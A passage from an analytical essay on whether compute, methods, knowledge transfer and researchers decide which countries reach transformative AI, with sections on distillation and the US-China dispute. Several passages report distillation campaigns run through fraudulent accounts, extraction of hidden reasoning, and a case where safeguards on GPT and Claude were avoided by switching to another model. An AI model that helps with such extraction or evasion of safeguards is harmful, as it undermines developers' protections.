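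They then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. The older networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. To match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

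This happens when one network's error falls more steeply than the other's as compute grows. Suppose the reducible part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a Transformer, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with C, an LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The Transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the advantage grows without limit as developers add compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern Transformers with a 2017-style version and found almost identical slopes, so the smaller inventions since then save roughly the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

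The only other change they found whose value depends on scale was the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. They calculated the gain using the two rules instead of running experiments. The rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger runs.

Finally, they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the compute of a notable model in 2023:

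- Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves a factor of 352.
- Dividing the budget correctly saves 3.7.
- Everything else they included saves 2.6.

Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in hardware over ten years.

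The results for 2023 are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the networks had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in either slope would therefore change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than these did. On the other hand, the paper's extrapolation to 2017 gives an advantage of 77, not far from the 60 that Ho's team had estimated by other means. The two changes also explained most of the gain even when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, though the amount is much less certain.

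If this is right, some measured software progress involved no new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains ever larger Transformers of one fixed design. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's methods appear to improve by 63% a year, even though the developer has only bought more chips. Their advantage over an earlier type of Transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison the rate of improvement is zero. A country that can't buy more chips shouldn't expect to benefit from software progress at the published rates.

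### What cheaper training does for countries

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs, which occur whether the savings come from better methods or cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance over time, including for the largest investors.

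The access effect is the best argument in this area for the sufficiency claim. If transformative AI requires a fixed level of capability and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling, more and more countries will have enough compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could then no longer control AI by controlling compute. The argument depends on progress continuing long enough and on the more efficient methods working in small training runs. The evidence on Transformers makes the second condition doubtful.

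The performance effect means that cheaper training doesn't by itself change the order of countries. Suppose countries A and B have training compute C_A and C_B, and both have access to methods that multiply its value by g. The ratio of their effective compute is

(g × C_A) / (g × C_B) = C_A / C_B

The gain cancels out. The sevenfold American lead over China in compute stays sevenfold whether methods have improved threefold or fiftyfold. China's developers can reach the level that American developers had earlier, but by then the Americans have moved on. (How long this takes depends on the rate of progress.)

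In practice the leaders also keep adding chips. By Ho's best guess, a country that trains with the same amount of compute every year would increase its effective compute tenfold each year. Frontier developers would increase theirs fiftyfold, because their training compute also grows fivefold. The country would improve quickly, but the leaders' advantage would still grow fivefold every year. Faster software progress wouldn't help it catch up unless it had better access to that progress than the leaders.

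An unchanged ratio can matter a lot or very little, depending on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that followers catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from being ahead. In direct contests, such as financial trading, even a small lead can be very valuable. A country that wants AI to improve its hospitals may not mind being two years behind, but a country that expects to face the leader's AI in a conflict probably would mind.

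A gain that depends on scale does not cancel out, because g is larger for the country with more compute. For example, if two developers in the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, one with 10¹⁵ FLOP and the other with 3 × 10¹⁶, both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the smaller would need 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to match its new results with LSTMs, and the larger would need 8.7 × 10¹⁷. The switch therefore widens the larger developer's lead in effective compute from 30-fold to 110-fold.

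Each such invention widens the gap once. American and Chinese developers all use Transformers already, so widening it again would take another method whose advantage grows with scale. Developers with little compute would also have trouble recognising such a method, since it might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing methods, in the small experiments they could run.

The same bias might partly reflect what researchers have been looking for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which

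capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become. But they suggest that the field may have found methods suited to large runs precisely because it expected to keep scaling up. People who faced a lasting shortage of compute would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Export controls have given Chinese developers that reason for several years.

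Some evidence on who has the better methods comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), in which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They separated the effect of training compute from improvements shared by the whole field and from lasting differences between developers. Shared improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period, or roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Differences between developers were much larger, with Microsoft, the most efficient apart from Nvidia, getting about 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer.

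Nationality explains little of the variation. By the same measure, the factors for Chinese developers are about 2 for DeepSeek, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 23 for 01.AI, compared with about 5 for Meta and 6 for Google. These figures are rough and exclude reasoning models, including DeepSeek's best-known work. Developers of smaller models showed a slight tendency to be more efficient, which is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion, but it was not statistically significant.

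Mertens and colleagues also found that methods matter most below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the exam fell by a factor of 50. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it. That share may be somewhat too high. They put the training compute of GPT-4.5, the best model in their study, at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is ten times Epoch AI's estimate. Using Epoch AI's figure would reduce compute's contribution to improvement at the frontier by about a quarter, but it would still be by far the largest contribution. Their results also held when they excluded the models with the most speculative compute figures.

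All of this assumes that a better method is available to everyone, which is often untrue, at least at first. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. While a method stays secret, g is larger for the country whose developers have it, and the ratio between countries changes even if neither buys another chip.

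## How methods and model capabilities pass between countries

A developer can keep a method secret for a while, but competitors usually learn it or find a substitute. If methods always reached every country with enough chips, people who argue that compute and data decide which countries reach transformative AI could safely ignore methods. Methods and capabilities pass between developers in five main ways: publications, researchers who change employers, reconstruction, downloadable models and distillation.

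Anson Ho proposed a test for such channels in Epoch AI's essay of April 2026 on whether companies with little compute can compete. A channel closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and a channel multiplies the value of the follower's compute by f and the leader's by l. The gap in effective compute becomes

10 × l / f

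If both gain threefold, the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower gains, it falls to about 3.3.

A channel that helps both sides equally fails this test, but it still lets the follower reach a given level of capability sooner, as cheaper training does.

### Publications and people

When a developer publishes a method, everyone can read it the same day, but they still need engineers to implement it and compute to test whether it works in their own models.

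Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, released papers and code for two of the methods it used in Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. OpenAI and Google can therefore use them too. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains both methods. The first, used in most of K3's attention layers, updates a fixed-size memory as the model reads, instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. The second lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, the second method matched a standard design with 20% less training compute. Moonshot says these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model.

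Publications therefore do little to close the gap between China and the United States, and they may now widen it. Chinese developers still publish a lot, while the leading American companies disclose much less than they used to. Those companies still read the literature, as Ho notes, and they have more compute to test what they find.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The new employer gets this knowledge almost at once but has to provide the chips to use it. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the company released Mixtral 8x7B that December. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues credit the model with moving open models towards the level of GPT-4 (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Some transfers are illegal. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for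 stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Researchers also move to the leaders, who pay more, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This movement probably helps the United States more than China.

### Reconstruction

A developer who knows that a result is possible can often reproduce it from a rough description. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind in London, won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind described the general design but withheld the details until July 2021. The day it published them, academics led by a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, their own program for the task, which had taken them about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy,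 compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's rough estimate it needed half the training compute.

The best-known case in language models began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects the compute used to train the underlying models, and is poor evidence of how much compute DeepSeek saved by following OpenAI's idea.

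R1 was also weaker at first. Cloutier and colleagues found it 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model on a set of benchmarks from that period. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI released its model. Among models that work as agents, Chinese open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation of models. That slightly overstates the fall, since their figures for the latest generation show a drop of 29 to 44%, and they chose different benchmarks for each generation.

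Reconstructing a leader's method spares the follower the expense of discovering which idea works. But even a company that understood every new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out themselves. Leaders can also copy, perhaps faster. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's approach within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

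### Downloadable weights

As soon as someone in another country downloads an open-weight model, that country has the full model without having to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The country still needs chips to run the model and engineers to adapt it. It may not get the training data or the full method, so it can't necessarily build the next version.

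In 2026 the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. This short gap helps countries without a leading developer most. It does much less for China's position against the United States, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and American companies can download them. For example, Nathan Lambert's guest Florian Brand said in the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap* that the American company Hugging Face used GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to investigate an attempted break-in after the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the analysis.

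A country that relies on downloaded models depends on their developers' decisions about what to release and who may use it. Tencent's licences used to forbid anyone in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea to use its models. Alibaba kept its best models closed for about two years, then promised in July 2026 to release the weights of its largest. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but has since moved towards closed ones.

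### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. This transfers abilities to the student without requiring the teacher's parameters. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses of the teacher: writing new training examples, revealing the step-by-step reasoning behind its answers, cleaning data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

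DeepSeek provided the clearest public example when it used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The scores below are percentages on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
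|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that distillation transfers abilities "with minimal performance loss". That is roughly true of the largest student model, which kept 91% of the score of its teacher, R1, on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

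The distillation itself was very cheap. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

But Alibaba had already pretrained the student model. It trained the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family on 18 trillion tokens. If it used as many for the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining that model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4,500 times as much as the distillation and nearly as much as R1's whole training. A country that wants to catch up through distillation therefore needs a good pretrained model first, although it can download one.

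Ho estimated how much extra pretraining would have produced the same scores without distillation. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute required several times over for GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH. This difference suggests that the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

The evidence on broader ability is indirect. Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of its developers' methods. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities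 several-fold. That would considerably narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

Of the five channels, distillation most clearly passes Ho's test, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. CNAS points out that it also reduces the work the follower's own chips must do, because the teacher model runs in American data centres. The follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

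### The dispute over Chinese models

American developers publicly accused Chinese competitors of unauthorised distillation in February 2026. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* describes a memo in which OpenAI told Congress that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran networks of these accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies partly through data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic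 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Lambert, who trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that 16 million exchanges would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. The companies' shares were also very unequal. If its exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek would have collected only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens.

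The US government then took up the accusation. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that capabilities built on such "fragile foundations" would not be reliable. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September of that year.

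The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. That is possible, but Fable 5 had been public for little more than a month when K3 came out, so its answers probably could have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

A Moonshot representative replied that K3 improved mainly because of original architecture, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The new architecture is real and documented in public papers, but the 2.5-fold efficiency gain is Moonshot's own figure. A company can also improve its architecture and distil at the same time. Architecture mostly makes training cheaper, while distilled answers mostly help in post-training.

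Lambert accepts that Chinese developers distil American models but doesn't think this is the main reason their models are good. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and answers from the model being distilled are ideal for this. But Lambert argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, where a big run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts at problems, and that using a model like Fable 5 to grade them all would be extremely expensive and too slow. Anthropic did catch DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, but all of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of such a run.

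Lambert also says that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher. The best open fine-tuning dataset for reasoning still relies on answers from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and people who tried newer teachers did not get better students. Another point from the podcast is that if distillation were enough, any company could match K3 by distilling it, which hasn't happened. This is a good argument that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but it could still contribute substantially. Lambert himself thinks distillation can gain a company a few months in a particular field.

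Nobody can determine from public evidence how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. CNAS explains that measuring this properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that those skills are easier to distil or that Chinese companies care more about them. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that developers often use a teacher model at several points in a long process, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

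The American countermeasures provide a partial test. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

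OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November and describes a combination of model training, detection and account bans. OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of connected accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at programming and security tasks than those trained on summaries, so hiding the reasoning should reduce what followers gain.

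佘 argues that Chinese models have already passed this test. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months, and many people took this as proof that they depended on distillation. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which narrowed the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on one widely used index. But Moonshot may have switched to distilling a different model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot both relied on GPT-6 Astra, which was much easier to extract reasoning from than its successor. A better test will come when Chinese developers have spent several months with only well-protected models to distil from.

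### Having a model and being able to run it

A country that obtains a model's weights still needs chips to use it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy requires at least 18 of them. A country with 1,000 H100s could load 55 copies, and a country with a million could load about 55,000. Each copy can serve many users, but the country with a million chips can do about a thousand times as much work with the same weights.

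So many people wanted to use Moonshot's K3 model in its first week that the company's servers were overloaded and users kept getting errors. Brand thinks Chinese developers have kept up partly because they have few customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. If so, they will lose some of that advantage as their models become popular. Ho expects countries with few chips to face another disadvantage, because companies that can run more copies of the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own AI research.

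Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. With delays like these, a competitor that starts distilling a model on the day of its release is already months behind.

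Such delays could lengthen or become permanent. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and Brand expects developers to keep more of their strongest models private, perhaps even from outside partners. Keeping them private would prevent distillation and make reconstruction harder, though researchers could still take what they know to another employer.

A company that keeps its best model private gives up revenue that could have bought more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for chips partly with money from customers, and according to The Information, Chinese AI companies are a growing group among the customers for Astra. But selling access to a model also gives competitors a chance to distil it.

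## Researchers, and how far AI can replace them

A country can copy a method or download a model, but it needs capable people to build a better one. Compute and data alone can decide which countries reach transformative AI only if such people can be found wherever there is enough compute, or if AI can do their work.

### What researchers add to compute

Researchers choose which experiments to run, and they build the software that trains one model across thousands of chips. Good training software can speed up training as much as a second cluster would. A training run that takes 10,000 H100s 100 days at 40% of their rated speed takes 200 days with software that reaches only 20%. If the run goes wrong on day 60 and the engineers have no usable earlier copy of the model, they lose 14.4 million chip-hours.

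Well-chosen experiments save compute too. If a researcher designs a test that predicts the result of a full training run using a thousandth of the compute, the developer can try 1,000 ideas with the compute needed for one full run. Researchers also need to judge which small tests to trust, because some methods only help in large runs.

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho credits DeepSeek's researchers with this kind of judgement. They found a way to compress the memory a model keeps of earlier text, and a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power by comparing several answers to the same problem. Ho suggests that a shortage of chips pushes developers to try such risky ideas, while companies with huge training runs stick to proven methods because they lose more if a run fails.

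But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ho reports that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments. If a developer hires ten times as many researchers without buying more chips, each researcher has only a tenth as much compute for experiments. Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho concludes that developers with more compute probably also innovate faster. That seems likely, but both companies also had many of the best researchers, so it's impossible to tell from their record how much their compute contributed.

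### Where researchers train and work

The longest-running data on AI researchers come from one conference, NeurIPS. The think tank MacroPolo tracked a sample of its authors in the Global AI Talent Tracker, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China has continued the series. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

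| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work there | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States. The Economist drew its own sample of 600 papers from the same conference and found a smaller Chinese lead, with 37% of authors working for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

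Both samples probably understate American strength. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion and that Chinese companies tend to work in the open, while leading American researchers increasingly work for secretive companies. Neither sample includes researchers who train models at OpenAI and publish nothing, and they are the kind who matter most here. The data are good evidence that China has a large and growing research workforce, but much weaker evidence about which country has the best model builders.

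Many of the people building American models are Chinese. When Meta staffed its "superintelligence lab" in 2025, half of the researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution. The contributors included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

Most Chinese researchers who work in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-born researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Few American-educated researchers move to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers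 lucrative grants. Yet Carnegie counts 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022.

The United States has more trouble attracting new people. In Stanford HAI's broader dataset of AI authors and inventors, which leaves out talent in China, the net flow into the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both as 12-month averages. Carnegie reports an American "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025, but that figure roughly equals the number of sampled authors who work in the United States minus the number who studied there, so it reflects moves made over whole careers, not only in 2025.

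Studies of DeepSeek, by contrast, seem to show that most of its researchers either spent their careers in China or ended up there. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 24% of the company's authors had ties to the United States and that nearly 70% of those now worked in China. The Hoover Institution's update of June 2026 covers 356 authors of seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

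The update's conclusion that American institutions "train researchers who leave" doesn't follow from data on DeepSeek. Anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for measuring retention because they started with people in the United States and followed them. But their 100 researchers were already established by 2019, and younger ones may be more willing to leave. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

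The Hoover data are better evidence that China can staff a leading developer mostly from its own universities. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, saying that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's breakthrough model. That is hard to reconcile with Hoover's figures, since nearly half of the traceable authors had held a foreign affiliation at some point and only 10 of the 31 who appear on all seven papers had worked solely in China. However, some of those affiliations may have been short visits or jobs rather than degrees.

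### Pay, chips and capital

American developers pay much more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month with 14 monthly payments a year, or between $100,000 and $200,000 annually. Even adjusted for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Ho suspects this is one reason most Chinese researchers at American institutions stay.

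The American share of AI researchers fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2025, while China's share grew by half. If researchers simply followed compute and pay, the American share should have risen, because the American share of the world's chips is rising and export controls kept good chips scarce in China. American companies' growing secrecy and stricter American visa rules probably each explain some of the shift, but I doubt they explain all of it. Researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours.

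Sheehan and Zhuang add that China offered few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago and now offers many. To keep its researchers, a country may therefore need enough compute for serious research, but not as much as the leading country has. The students in Córdoba leave Argentina because they can't get the chips for serious research. A researcher in Beijing has fewer chips than one in San Francisco, but enough to do work that the whole field reads.

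Investors also follow talent. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and wrote several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, which has since raised more than a billion dollars and built the Kimi models. He is one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China, so losing even a few researchers can leave a country with a strong new competitor.

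Money doesn't always buy compute, though. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). Success can also make a team look more talented. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in Hoover's first study and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's own papers. A correlation between talent and good models is therefore as hard to interpret as one between compute and good models.

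### How well compute can replace researchers

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For AI research, a common version is

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research and L is research labour. The weight on compute is γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a developer minimising its costs raises compute per researcher by roughly 20% when σ is 2, but only by about 5% when σ is 0.5.

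When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer can increase its output without limit by adding only one of them. When σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually holds everything back. Suppose both inputs start at 1, have equal weight, and a country then gets 100 times as much compute with the same researchers. Its research effort grows

- 30-fold if σ is 2,
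- 10-fold if σ is 1 (where the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ)),
- less than 2-fold if σ is 0.5, and it would stay below 2-fold with infinitely many chips.

The results are the same for a country that gets 100 times as many researchers and no new chips. A high σ therefore supports the claim about compute and data less than it first appears to. It would let a country with many chips manage with few experts, or the reverse, whereas a country needs both if σ is low.

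Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they compared each company's compute per employee with the relative prices of labour and compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee grew proportionally even more. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

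Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of frontier models, and that a fixed amount of compute buys fewer of these as frontier models grow. In place of K it uses the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × research compute / training compute

where x is how many times smaller than a full run a useful experiment can be. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive faster than wages rose. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

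Whitfill and Wu don't say which specification is right. The first fits the data better. But adding training compute to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

Measuring research compute is a bigger problem. No company publishes the figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation for the near-frontier specification, so the estimate of σ depends only on changes in headcounts, which include sales and office staff.

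They call the results of their robustness checks "qualitatively similar". Most are, but one way of calculating the price of compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line. I think the study leaves the question open. The evidence that some methods work much better in large runs slightly supports the near-frontier version, because researchers can't confirm such methods with small experiments alone.

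### When AI does the research

Whitfill and Wu also show how automation changes the formula. If an AI system can do everything a researcher does, total research labour becomes

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. Suppose two countries each have enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers. One also has 5,000 human researchers and the other has 50. The first has 105,000 researchers in all and the second has 100,050, a difference of only 5%.

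According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself and compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. Compute would then supply the research work as well, and a shortage of experts would hardly matter. This possibility is the strongest case for the claim that compute decides which countries reach transformative AI.

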